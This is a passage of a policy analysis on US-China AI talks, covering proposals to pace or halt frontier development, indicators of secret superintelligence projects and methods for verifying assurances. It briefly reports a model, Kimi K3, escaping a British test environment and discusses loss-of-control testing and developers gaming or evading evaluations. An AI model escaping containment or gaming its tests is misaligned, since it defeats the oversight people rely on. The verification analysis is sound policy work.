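Bessent had already dismissed a pause on 8 September, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Pacing is milder than a pause, but his objection applies to both, and there is good evidence for it. Chan (2026) explains in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies are short of computing power and think runaway self-improvement is still a long way off. They see no crisis that would justify slowing down, and they would rather catch up. They were close behind in March 2026, when the best American model led by only 2.7% on a Stanford AI Index measure cited in Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026). On 2 December Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount"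 (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

Still, Bessent's argument relies on a weak assumption, that China would race ahead regardless. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, reports often hearing the same argument from people around the AI industry, many of whom tell him they are not experts on China and then defend American strategy with claims about China. Alvin Wang Graylin, a former technology executive interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, calls this assumption one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the two countries.

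Chinese commentators make the same argument about the United States. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, says in Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that no American company will really slow down and that all of them want others to do so "while they keep running". Each side is refusing partly because it expects the other to refuse. The Center for American Progress recommends that American officials ask China whether it is open to pacing. China would probably say no at present, but Washington would hear its reasons directly and be more likely to notice if the answer changed.

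*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) makes the most ambitious proposal, a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training runs that used more than 10^24 calculations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. It would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer. The two governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and check how they were used.

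The ban would immediately stop companies from training models with as much computation as DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 calculations, four times the limit. People could still use existing models.

Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would surrender the American lead in AI, give up useful technology, expose some secrets to inspectors and hurt industry and financial markets. A Chinese official might see the bargain differently, because if everyone stops training large models but keeps existing ones, the country with the better models stays ahead for a while. Scher and colleagues agree with Bessent that the United States would achieve little by stopping alone, since they estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They conclude that both countries should stop together, but accept that the political will does not yet exist.

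The table sets out what each government would have to give up.

| Proposal | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Silence about its companies' accidents | Silence about its companies' accidents |
| Exchange of testing methods | Some secrecy in a field where it probably leads | Some secrecy about how well it understands its own models |
| AI safety in parallel | Sole use of some safety techniques | The hope of trading safety for chips |
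| Center for American Progress's five results | Full freedom to race, and private ownership of research on control | Full freedom to catch up, and private ownership of research on control |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Its lead, and its companies' right to train larger models | Its chance to overtake, and secrecy about its chips |

### What to keep off it

Singer and Sheehan would refuse to relax American chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. Sheehan thinks a government that adopts safety measures as a concession will carry them out half-heartedly, and he would walk away from the talks if Chinese officials wanted only chips.

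Americans would have to leave out their own complaint that Chinese companies copy American models through distillation. Chan told a congressional committee that this copying is serious but doesn't fully explain China's progress, because Chinese labs have also made real innovations. The Center for American Progress fears that the two grievances could take up all the available time.

These quarrels would be easier to exclude if they could be discussed elsewhere, and Bessent and He's trade consultations could take both. But excluding them is a bigger concession for China, since its officials most wanted to discuss chips in Geneva. If they can't raise the subject, they may see little reason to send anyone important.

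### The state broadcaster's two conditions

On 30 August 2026, Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published a long attack on Anthropic that also set two conditions for "substantive" talks. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) notes that the account often signals official thinking. The post is therefore worth reading closely, but it does not commit the government.

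The first condition is that the two countries jointly distinguish genuine security threats from mere technological competition. The Center for American Progress welcomes this as the place to begin. Drawing that distinction could also bring chips back into the talks, because the two countries would have to agree on how to classify US export controls. Washington defends the controls as a security measure, while Beijing calls them an attempt to hold back a competitor.

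The post's second condition is that Washington first prove that its rules bind American companies too. The US government would have to investigate those companies and subject them to outside audits. The companies would also have to publish the rules of their "identification mechanisms", which probably means the methods Anthropic uses to spot customers in China.

Both conditions reflect the fear that Sullivan described, that any American limit is a trap. The post accuses the United States of trying to turn its own "safety limits" into default rules for the whole world. Two weeks later, an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Chinese officials some reason for that suspicion. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the essay urged the industry to slow down and also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China.

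The best reply to the trap objection would be proof that Washington restrains its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington mostly does. In 2026 the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The testing scheme that Trump ordered in June did not cover Chinese open-weight models. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute* calls all this a complete reversal, saying that as late as March the administration would have called holding back an American model "nuts".

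Beijing could reasonably reject much of that evidence. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that the June action against Anthropic required the company to suspend foreign users' access, so from Shanghai it looks like another export control. One state's audits don't start for more than a year. The testing scheme is the strongest evidence, but the government has kept its terms secret, and people have gone to court to get them published. Washington does restrain its companies, but it can't prove this to Beijing while the terms are secret. Publishing them would be an easy way to meet much of the condition.

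The condition may also be a way to stall, because the post doesn't specify how much proof would be enough. American officials could ask how much is needed, and then apply the same standard to China. China requires companies to register most new public models and pass tests before release, which is more than US federal law requires. But Chan notes that China's rules mainly address political and social risks. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that a mandatory safety standard for AI agents was still in draft, and that Kimi K3 had escaped from a British test environment in August.

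China agreed to the dialogue less than four weeks after the post, although Washington had published none of the proof demanded. The conditions were therefore probably an opening position, though Beijing may be saving them for the first working session, when the talks become "substantive".

### What unofficial talks can do

Outside experts can work on these subjects without waiting for either government to accept a condition, and some have done so for years. The Brookings Institution and CISS, the Tsinghua security centre, have run a track 2 dialogue on AI and international security since 2019. It has produced a glossary of AI terms, which could be useful now that one government has renamed AI. Participants had discussed the danger of AI in nuclear command well before Biden and Xi made their statement in Lima. That suggests the dialogue had some influence, though officials in either country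 could easily have had the same idea independently.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao agreed on several red lines. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Six months later, China's official safety framework warned about AI that copies itself, but the timing is weak evidence that the meeting influenced the regulators.

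Company staff have also taken part in such talks. In 2023 people from OpenAI and Anthropic met Chinese experts privately in Geneva, and the Financial Times later reported that the White House knew about the meetings. The National Committee on U.S.–China Relations, which published the experts' paper on the digital economy, hosted Bessent's November speech, and China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. Officials on both sides evidently keep in touch with the people who run these dialogues. It is much harder to establish whether they use the results, especially for track 1.5 talks, because the officials who attend usually expect nobody to quote them.

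A convener could improve the odds by asking each government to name one official who receives the experts' reports and answers them. The level of the talks can then depend on how ambitious the proposal is. Incident reporting belongs in track 1 because only governments can promise it. Testing methods suit track 1.5, where engineers can talk while officials listen. Talks on pacing or halting AI development can start in track 2, where experts can work out the details of an idea without either government endorsing it. Scher and colleagues drafted a full treaty so that leaders would have a text ready if they ever wanted one.

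## Choosing measures that separate ordinary development from a strategic project

Participants in the talks will have to decide which AI projects should worry the other country. People on both sides have already asked for a dividing line. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, urges states to distinguish destabilising AI projects from acceptable use, so that nobody sabotages a data centre that merely serves consumers. On the Chinese side, Yuyuan Tantian's first condition for talks was a line between "genuine security threats" and "mere technological competition", according to Deccan Chronicle.

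Neither explains how to tell whether a project is ordinary development or a strategic project. Hendrycks and colleagues put consumer services at the safe end and "intelligence recursion" at the dangerous end, but most frontier work lies in between. They argue that the threat of sabotage lets a state demand inspections, but they don't say what an inspector should look for.

The Chinese post, from Yuyuan Tantian, is even vaguer. It repeats a Chinese ministry's complaint that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could send users' locations and identities to remote servers without their consent. If a programming assistant counts as a security threat, much ordinary software would too.

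The Center for American Progress suggests that the two governments start with a narrow definition and widen it later. This is sensible, but the governments would still have to write the definition themselves, and either could stall if it didn't want to agree on one.

A good definition would tell officials what they are worried about, but they would also need indicators, which are observable facts that are more likely if a strategic project exists than if it does not. Activity that looks alarming is a poor indicator if ordinary companies do it too. A good indicator must also be visible to the other government and hard to fake.

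### Compute, chips and power

Size is the easiest indicator to observe. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, measures chillers and cooling towers in satellite and aerial photographs to estimate how much power a site can use. Its researchers then check the estimate against permits and company statements. A site takes between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of power, so a rival has time to notice it.

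A rule that treated any very large site as suspicious would flag commercial projects, because the biggest sites all belong to companies. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest in November was New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had about 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, about 824. (Another Epoch AI page lists Colossus 2 at 1,246, which would make it the largest.) For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so officials would have to revise the rule about twice a year.

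An American analyst might learn slightly more from the size of a Chinese data centre. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A Chinese site as big as Colossus 2 would therefore be more surprising than another American one, though a company would also build one if it obtained enough chips.

Photographs also say little about who is using a site. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, the listed owner of the chips at one Chinese site changed from VNET, a data centre company, to "ByteDance (speculative)". Colossus 1 belongs to SpaceXAI, but Epoch lists Anthropic, a competitor, as its user. The estimates themselves can move a long way. In October Epoch raised its figure for Abilene by half, from 509,000 to 764,000 H100-equivalents. (One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia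 H100, a common AI chip.)

Larger computing sites are harder for a government to hide. Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's treaty, think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding a site with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult.

Power use reveals the larger sites, since 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). But the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much, so a determined state could power a site without the public grid. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) compares hiding places and finds that the sea is a poor one, because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs. A converted mine would be easier to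 maintain. An ordinary industrial building would be easier to set up than a mine, since nobody would notice the deliveries or the staff.

Chip sales set a rough limit on what a government could hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them, and predicts that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for, which is the most a hidden cluster could contain. That limit is not very reassuring, because a million chips could fill one of the largest sites in the world. But to build a hidden site that large, one project would have to collect nearly all of the missing chips without anyone noticing.

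### What a compute threshold would catch

Negotiators could limit the number of calculations used to train a model instead of looking at buildings. MIRI's draft treaty bans training above 10^24 calculations and requires approval above 10^22. For models that predate the treaty, it also bans further training above 10^23, because people have already downloaded many of them and no government could take them back. Any group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared site.

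Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 calculations and two years to reach 10^24, so someone with a small undeclared cluster could not easily train a banned model. For training runs between these limits, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each run, and developers could use only methods on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

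Nearly every frontier developer would exceed the upper limit. By mid-2025, companies had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it, including gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI that used about five times the permitted training compute. If the Abilene site could train one model on all its chips at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, it would pass the limit in about 22 minutes.

So the threshold separates large AI projects from small ones, regardless of who runs them or why. Under the draft, if anyone trains a model beyond the limits without permission, the parties must assume that the aim is superintelligence. That is reasonable under a worldwide ban, since a company with an innocent purpose could have applied for an exception. Without a ban, the same rule would require governments to assume that every leading AI company is aiming for superintelligence. In the current dialogue,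 a threshold could at most decide which projects the governments tell each other about, and it would have to be much higher.

Any threshold also goes out of date as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slower rate, a model that needs 10^24 calculations today would need fewer than 10^22 after about four years, and could then escape monitoring. At the faster rate, this would take less than 14 months. Developers can also spread a training run over several small sites, or make a model more capable by letting it run longer on each problem, which a limit on training doesn't cover.

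### Algorithms and test scores

Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers recommends watching for new algorithms, new model designs and ways to learn more from the same data. These can matter as much as chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the calculations needed to about a seventh, a gain equal to two years of normal progress.

Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, so everyone could see it. A company could easily hide a similar discovery, because there would be no building to photograph and the whole idea might fit in a short document. Hiding it would also be ordinary, since companies are always looking for better methods and have good commercial reasons to keep them secret.

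A high test score is weak evidence of a hidden discovery, because an analyst can't tell from the score whether the developer found a better algorithm, bought more chips than anyone knew about, or copied a competitor. DeepSeek-R1 surprised people partly for this reason. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have come close to American ones through talent, loopholes in the export controls, and distillation, but it wants stricter controls, so its claim needs some caution. Developers also decide which version of a model to submit, so a government could keep its best model away from the tests.

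Test scores don't even reliably show which country is ahead. Barnett and Scher list how to measure the American lead as an open research question. A sudden jump in scores is worth investigating, but companies have made many such jumps without state help.

### How far AI does the research

The share of AI research done by AI is closer to what MAIM's supporters fear. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish recursion, which is fully autonomous, from the help that AI already gives researchers. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working together, each doing excellent research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress were only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

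*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes ways to measure how close a company is to this. The company could count the share of code changes and experiments that AI agents complete, or the share of standard research engineering tasks they can do. It could also track how much more its chips can do because of better algorithms. The paper leaves open which figures companies should have to report.

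Some automation of AI development is now normal. The Center for American Progress notes that a leading developer says its models have already begun to automate the development of their successors. A high share of AI-written code would therefore be weak evidence of a strategic project. Knowing whether people still choose the experiments and approve each new training run would be much more informative. An AI company that wants to keep control has strong reason to require those approvals, even when its agents do most of the work.

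Rivals can see very little of this. Barnett points out that a model capable of AI research could speed up progress just by running, without any new large training run. From outside, a site running AI researchers might use power in much the same way as a site that answers customers' questions. Monitoring that only separates training from everyday use would miss this research.

Figures for the share of development work done by AI would have to come from the developers, who could easily adjust them. A company selling a programming assistant gains by reporting a high share, while a government hiding a project would want to report a low one. There is also no agreed way to count an experiment that a person suggests and an AI agent finishes. This is probably the best indicator on the list if both sides can trust the figures, and otherwise one of the worst.

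### Unreleased models and silent researchers

A developer with a secret project would keep its best models to itself, but every developer has a better model inside the company than the one it sells, because testing before release takes time. Governments now add to the delay, as with the American testing scheme and the temporary withdrawal of Mythos and Fable.

So a gap of a few months is ordinary, and it will grow if governments become more careful. Treating it as a warning sign would penalise the developers who test most thoroughly. A gap of more than a year, with no safety reason and no plan to sell the model, would be harder to explain.

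Outsiders often learn about internal models through accidents, such as the Hugging Face attack and a similar incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. They can also learn about them from leaks, departing staff and government testers. A company that wanted to mislead a rival could release a decent model every few months and keep a much better one hidden.

Publications are easier to follow. In *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests keeping lists of the most important Chinese organisations and researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research. Barnett thinks a government would find it hard to recruit the best of them in secret because there are so few.

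A halt in publishing is stronger evidence of a secret project when many leading researchers stop at once, as Flyorov noticed in 1942, though companies also stop publishing to protect their methods. A team that had moved to a secret site could easily hide this for a while by publishing a backlog of finished papers one at a time. The sign will also become weaker if AI takes over more of the research, because a secret programme would then need fewer researchers.

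### State direction and military use

Hendrycks and colleagues don't think a superintelligence project has to be run by a government, so a measure that looks only for government-run projects could miss one. They write that powerful corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects" that aim to build superintelligence. They also describe a state project, a desert compound full of government researchers, which they expect satellites to spot easily. A government that knew this could rent space in a company's data centre instead.

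Budgets, laws, procurement records and managers' backgrounds can show state involvement. But governments also get involved in ordinary AI for many reasons, and they are often secretive about it. The Center for American Progress calls the American testing scheme a secret, de facto licensing system, and Beijing could see that scheme as the US government taking control of its AI companies.

A refusal to answer questions is also weak evidence. Barnett expects states to keep inspectors out of military data centres and classified research programmes even when these contain no forbidden AI work, so a refusal would leave a rival equally suspicious whether or not the state was hiding such work.

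Military contracts are also common among ordinary companies. Fudan University describes Anthropic as deeply involved in American national security, but recounts that in early 2026 the company refused a Pentagon request to remove restrictions from its contract. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the defence secretary labelled the company a national security supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. A Chinese analyst who counted only Anthropic's defence work would have treated it as an arm of the state in the same month that the government was trying to cut ties with it.

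### Combining the signs

None of these indicators settles the question alone, so analysts have to combine them. To illustrate how with invented numbers, suppose an American agency studies 1,000 expansions by Chinese AI companies and believes that 5% of them hide a state programme. That makes 50 hidden programmes and 950 ordinary expansions.

Suppose 90% of hidden programmes buy large numbers of chips, and so do 40% of ordinary expansions. The agency would then see large purchases by 45 hidden programmes and 380 ordinary companies. If it learns only that one company has bought many chips, the chance that a programme is behind it is

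45 / (45 + 380) = about 11%.

The purchase has doubled the probability, but the company is still very likely to be doing something ordinary.

Next, the company's researchers stop publishing. Suppose this happens in 60% of hidden programmes and 10% of ordinary expansions. Of the chip buyers, 27 hidden programmes and 38 ordinary companies would have gone quiet, so the probability rises to

27 / (27 + 38) = about 42%.

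This is just under the 43% at which sabotage looked better than waiting in the earlier example, and well over the 29% that applied when sabotage had smaller downsides. After seeing two fairly common signs, the agency has gone from thinking a strategic project was unlikely to being close to attacking, even though most companies that show both signs are innocent.

The calculation assumes that ordinary companies stop publishing for reasons unrelated to their chip purchases. They may not be. Tighter export controls, for example, could lead a company both to stockpile chips and to stop publishing. Suppose one ordinary expansion in ten still goes quiet overall, but every one of them is also a big chip buyer. That would be 95 of the 380 buyers instead of 38, and the probability would be

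27 / (27 + 95) = about 22%.

At 22%, waiting is better under either assumption about how much harm sabotage would do. An analyst who overlooked the export controls would have counted much of the same evidence twice. The same kind of mistake can also make the estimate too low. If ordinary companies with many chips usually publish more to attract customers, silence from one of them is stronger evidence of a strategic project. If 19 of the 380 companies were quiet, the probability would be about 59%.

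The starting estimate matters just as much, and it is mostly a guess.

| Starting probability | After chip purchases | After silence, if the signs are unrelated | After silence, if they share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 12% | 5% |
| 5% | 11% | 42% | 22% |
| 10% | 20% | 60% | 38% |

Two agencies with the same evidence could recommend opposite actions because one started with a probability of 5% and the other with 10%. They should at least record their starting probabilities.

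Reassuring evidence should change the estimate too. If the researchers in the original example keep publishing, 18 hidden programmes and 342 ordinary companies remain, and the probability drops back to 5%. But once a government knows that its rival is counting papers, it can tell its secret teams to keep publishing. If only 20% of hidden programmes stopped publishing instead of 60%, a halt in publishing would raise the probability to about 19%, and continued publishing would offer little reassurance. Negotiators should expect governments to manipulate any indicator named in a public agreement, and should prefer indicators that remain hard to fake.

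### Three hard cases

The table applies the indicators to three kinds of project that could easily cause arguments.

| Indicator | Private firm seeking superintelligence | Government science platform | Secret military cyber model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large compute | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Secret algorithms | Yes | Some | Possibly |
| AI does much of the AI research | Likely to increase | Possible, but not the stated purpose | Not needed |
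| Best model unreleased | For months | Varies | Permanently |
| Researchers stop publishing | Some | Few | A small team |
| State direction | No | Yes, openly | Yes, secretly |
| Military use | Often some | Possible | Yes |

Only the private firm, of the three, is trying to build superintelligence, but an analyst who looked only for state secrecy and military control would worry most about the cyber model.

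#### A private firm without state orders

This firm says openly that it wants to build superintelligence, and no official has told it to. A Chinese official applying Yuyuan Tantian's distinction might have to call its work technological competition, because it is a company competing with other companies. Hendrycks and colleagues would worry about the firm if it began recursive AI development, whoever owned it.

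The most useful measure is whether people in a firm still decide what its AI researches and when to train the next model. Looking for state control would miss a private firm's strategic project until a government took it over, and size wouldn't help because firms with more modest aims build equally large sites. If people in the firm stop making these decisions, the other country has reason to worry even if the firm's own government doesn't know. Each government would therefore need to learn more about its companies before it could reassure its rival.

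#### A government science platform

The US government publicly announced the Genesis Mission's features that might look worrying together: a large amount of computing power, state direction and a parent department that is also responsible for nuclear warheads. It also compared the mission to the Manhattan Project. A government could use a science platform as cover for a secret superintelligence programme, but it would then have little reason to make that comparison in public.

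The best evidence would be how the platform's computing time is used. Research on fusion, new materials and biotechnology needs different models from a project that aims to automate all research. American national laboratories already publish lists of many of the research projects given time on their largest computers. If these lists continued and accounted for most of the computing time, Beijing could be somewhat less concerned. If a growing share went to unnamed work, or to agents that experiment on AI itself, Beijing would be right to ask why. China could publish the same information about its state computing centres.

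#### A secret military cyber model

An army unit could train an open-weight model to break into foreign networks without a large data centre. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 100 H100s would take about 12 days to perform all 10^23 calculations that the draft treaty allows for older models. A site of that size would be hard to find. Once trained, the model could run on a handful of chips.

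Almost every measure discussed so far would miss this project, but the project is also very unlikely to produce superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which a country could gain from, for example, a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a rival's infrastructure, from a "strategic monopoly", which would also overturn nuclear deterrence. A cyber model could give a country subnuclear dominance if it worked extremely well.

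A commercial model could still be a security threat. Deccan Chronicle reports that Chinese officials already worry about Anthropic's Mythos and ask why the company won't let China use it for normal purposes. Mythos is a company's product, so a secret military model would presumably cause more alarm if anyone discovered it.

Neither government is likely to declare such a model, and a promise to do so would be hard to believe. It makes more sense to treat it as a weapon and negotiate over its use, for example by agreeing not to attack hospitals or nuclear command systems. Putting it on the same list as superintelligence projects would make it harder to agree on either.

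### A draft list for negotiators

The first version should use information that each government could provide without giving away a model. Both governments would still need a way to make companies report their figures on automated research. Inspections and equipment suppliers' records, two of the methods discussed in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), could be added later.

Negotiators could start with these seven points:

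1. Neither government will call a project strategic solely because it has a large data centre, a high test score or a military customer.
2. Each government will declare the location, owner and main user of every AI site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. A false declaration about a smaller site would be harder to catch.
3. Each government will collect figures from its largest developers on how much of their AI research AI systems carry out, and will share them as broad ranges.
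4. Each government will notify the other if a developer lets AI systems begin training a new general model without a person's approval.
5. Government science platforms will publish how they divide their computing time, including the share that goes to research on AI itself.
6. Either government may ask for an explanation if it sees two signs that have no obvious common cause. Military cyber models will go to separate talks between officers.
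7. Officials will review the numbers every six months and drop any indicator that has become too common or too easy to fake.

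## Making assurances believable without giving away secrets

A government that agreed to a list of measures would still have to persuade its rival that its answers were true. The easiest answer is a denial. If Washington asked about a data centre in Inner Mongolia and Beijing denied that it housed a secret programme, Washington would learn very little, because Beijing would say the same if the programme existed.

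The earlier example shows how little. Chip purchases and silent researchers had raised an American agency's estimate of the probability of a hidden state programme to about 42%, with 27 hidden programmes against 38 ordinary companies. Suppose China would issue a denial in 95% of the innocent cases and 90% of the guilty ones, since even an innocent government sometimes refuses to answer on principle. After a denial, the probability is

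24.3 / (24.3 + 36.1) = about 40%.

An inspection could tell the agency much more. Suppose inspectors would report nothing suspicious at 80% of innocent sites and 20% of guilty ones. Starting again from 42%, a clean report leaves

5.4 / (5.4 + 30.4) = about 15%.

Adding the government's denial to the clean report would lower the probability of guilt only to 14%. A clean report is four times as likely if the government is innocent as if it is guilty, but a denial is barely more likely. An assurance is believable to the extent that a guilty state could not give it, or would suffer serious harm from giving it. A second clean report would lower the probability to about 4%, provided that the second team was not likely to miss the same things as the first.

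Washington should still ask for the denial, because silence would be informative. With these numbers, 5% of innocent states and 10% of guilty ones would stay silent, so silence would raise the probability of guilt to about 59%. Governments have a strong reason to avoid that suspicion, so they deny almost automatically.

### Declarations, published tests and notices

The statements on human control that followed the Lima and Shenzhen meetings are weak assurances because nobody can check them. Listeners also discount them for political reasons. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, suggests that China voices concern about AI safety "to make the Americans look bad", according to *MAD problem* (2026), an article in The Economist.

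A declaration is more useful when it is specific enough to test. An analyst can check the claim that "this site has 120,000 chips and a shopping company rents them", but has nothing to test in "we have no secret programme". RAND's *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, starts from detailed declarations for this reason. Inspectors then have to establish four things: that the owners described their computing work accurately, that the work follows the rules, that known data centres are doing nothing else, and that no hidden data centres exist. The whole system is only about as good as the weakest of these checks, because a cheat will choose whichever is easiest to get around.

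Published safety tests cover the second of these and little else. They can show that a developer looked for dangerous abilities and what it found, but they also reveal some of what the model can do. Companies in both countries can publish them today, though Chinese readers doubt the American ones. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua's security centre, Dong complains that when an American model is certified as safe, outsiders can hardly tell whether its developer alone assessed it.

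An American could ask a similar question about China's certificates. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a scheme in which Chinese companies register models for testing by CAICT, a state research academy that issues certificates and publicises the results. A company that registers one model does not have to disclose its others.

Testing the rival's public products directly would not solve this. Baker and colleagues point out that a developer might recognise a foreign tester from the questions or the internet address and supply a tamer model. The tester would also miss anything the developer never released, such as a system used for cyberattacks or risky research.

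Notice of large training runs would at least cover models that do not exist yet. The two governments could exchange notices now if they made their companies report such runs. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1988, to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. But a missile shows up on radar even if nobody announced it, and a training run does not, so a notice about training proves only that the government is willing to admit to that run. It also reveals roughly when a company will have a new model and how much it is spending, which competitors would like to know.

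### Why safety data can help a rival

Exchanging test methods would bring engineers into the process. Officials could learn whether the other country checks for the right dangers, such as a model that can invent new pathogens or escape its operators' control. But a good explanation of why a model is safe often includes information about how it works.

In *MAD problem*, Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University says it is hard to distinguish the data people use to monitor AI safety from the information that matters for developing AI. For example, a test of whether a model can improve the program that trains it consists of difficult engineering tasks and a way to score the answers. A developer could use the same tasks and scores to train a model to do that work. If the results came with an account of which techniques had helped, a rival could skip months of failed experiments.

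Shoker and colleagues were more optimistic in 2023. They held that safety and performance were separate lines of research, so countries could cooperate on safety and keep their performance research to themselves, and they noted that AI companies often publish their safety tests. This is true of some safety work. A rival would learn almost nothing about building a better model from a filter that blocks questions about bombs. But the tests that matter most here measure whether AI can do AI research, and Ding seems closer to the truth about those. Sheehan, who favours exchanges, also thinks that working out how to test for an ability is close to working out how to build it. If the technical details looked too risky to discuss, he would have the two sides discuss their general approach to testing instead.

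China and the United States have different reasons to fear leaks. Some people in China worry that requests for safety data are a ruse to take their technology. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment says that Chinese strategists generally distrust agreements with a rival that has better technology, partly because of the unequal treaties that foreign powers imposed on China in the nineteenth century. American companies have more to lose from copying because their models are more advanced. A country that is behind may also not want to reveal how far behind it is.

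The Economist's article describes a compromise in which both governments would adopt the same tests for dangerous behaviour but keep the results to themselves. They could begin soon, since they would only have to agree on what to measure. Each would know that the other had the means to notice a dangerous model. In a crisis, officials could also say that a model had crossed a threshold and expect their counterparts to understand.

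However, this arrangement offers hardly any assurance about a secret project. A government secretly building superintelligence would also want good tests for loss of control, so it would readily agree to adopt them. Its rival would not learn whether it had run the tests, on which models, or with what results.

Sharing the tests in full would also let a developer train a model to pass them without making it any safer, as Harack (2026) warns in *AI Verification*. Some questions are dangerous to share, because a test of knowledge about biological weapons has to contain some of that knowledge. The two governments could share the subjects and scoring rules and each keep a set of questions secret, but someone would then have to put one country's secret questions to the other country's secret model.

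### Outside evaluators inside companies

Outsiders could work inside the company, examining a model before release, including versions the public will never see, and asking the staff what else the company is training. Evaluators already do part of this, but Harack notes that developers generally let them only question a model and read its answers. They seldom see the training data, the algorithms or the weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone who can copy them has the model.

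The choice of evaluator matters as much as the access. The British government's AI Security Institute was the only non-American government body to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, according to *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, from tomsmilton's personal newsletter. Washington might believe the institute's findings, but Beijing would have reason to doubt them because Britain is a close American ally. A Chinese institute would face the same difficulty in Washington. The two countries could use a joint team, or evaluators from a country that both trust, but American companies would probably resist admitting anyone chosen by Beijing.

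Software can replace some of these people. In a demonstration that Harack describes, the British institute, Anthropic and a non-profit called OpenMined inspected code together, then ran it on data that each had kept private. The technique relies on "confidential computing", a feature of some recent AI chips that keeps data hidden while a program uses it. One party sees only the result, but can be sure that the agreed program ran on the right data.

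In principle, this would meet much of Ding's concern. A Chinese institute could supply secret questions, an American company could supply a secret model, and the machine would output only "pass" or "fail". Both sides can read a program beforehand to confirm that it keeps nothing, whereas human inspectors remember what they see. But a long series of results would gradually reveal a good deal about the model, so the two sides would have to limit the number of tests.

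Harack thinks confidential computing is good enough today for commercial models but perhaps not for state secrets, because it wasn't designed to withstand a determined attack by China or the United States. Even if a test is perfectly secure, a government could submit a harmless model in place of the one it actually uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart finished at MIRI in November 2024, suggests checking that the code and weights under test match those the developer actually trained or deployed. Scher and Thiergart add that the science of testing is so young that tests may remain unable to measure many important properties, however secure the machines are.

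### Watching sites, counting chips and sending inspectors

Governments already watch data centres from outside, without anyone's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) concludes that remote methods can also detect unusual patterns in electricity use, chip imports and payments, but may fail against a serious effort to hide them. The watched country gives up nothing it could have kept private. Like satellite photographs, these methods can expose a false declaration about a building but can't show what happens inside it.

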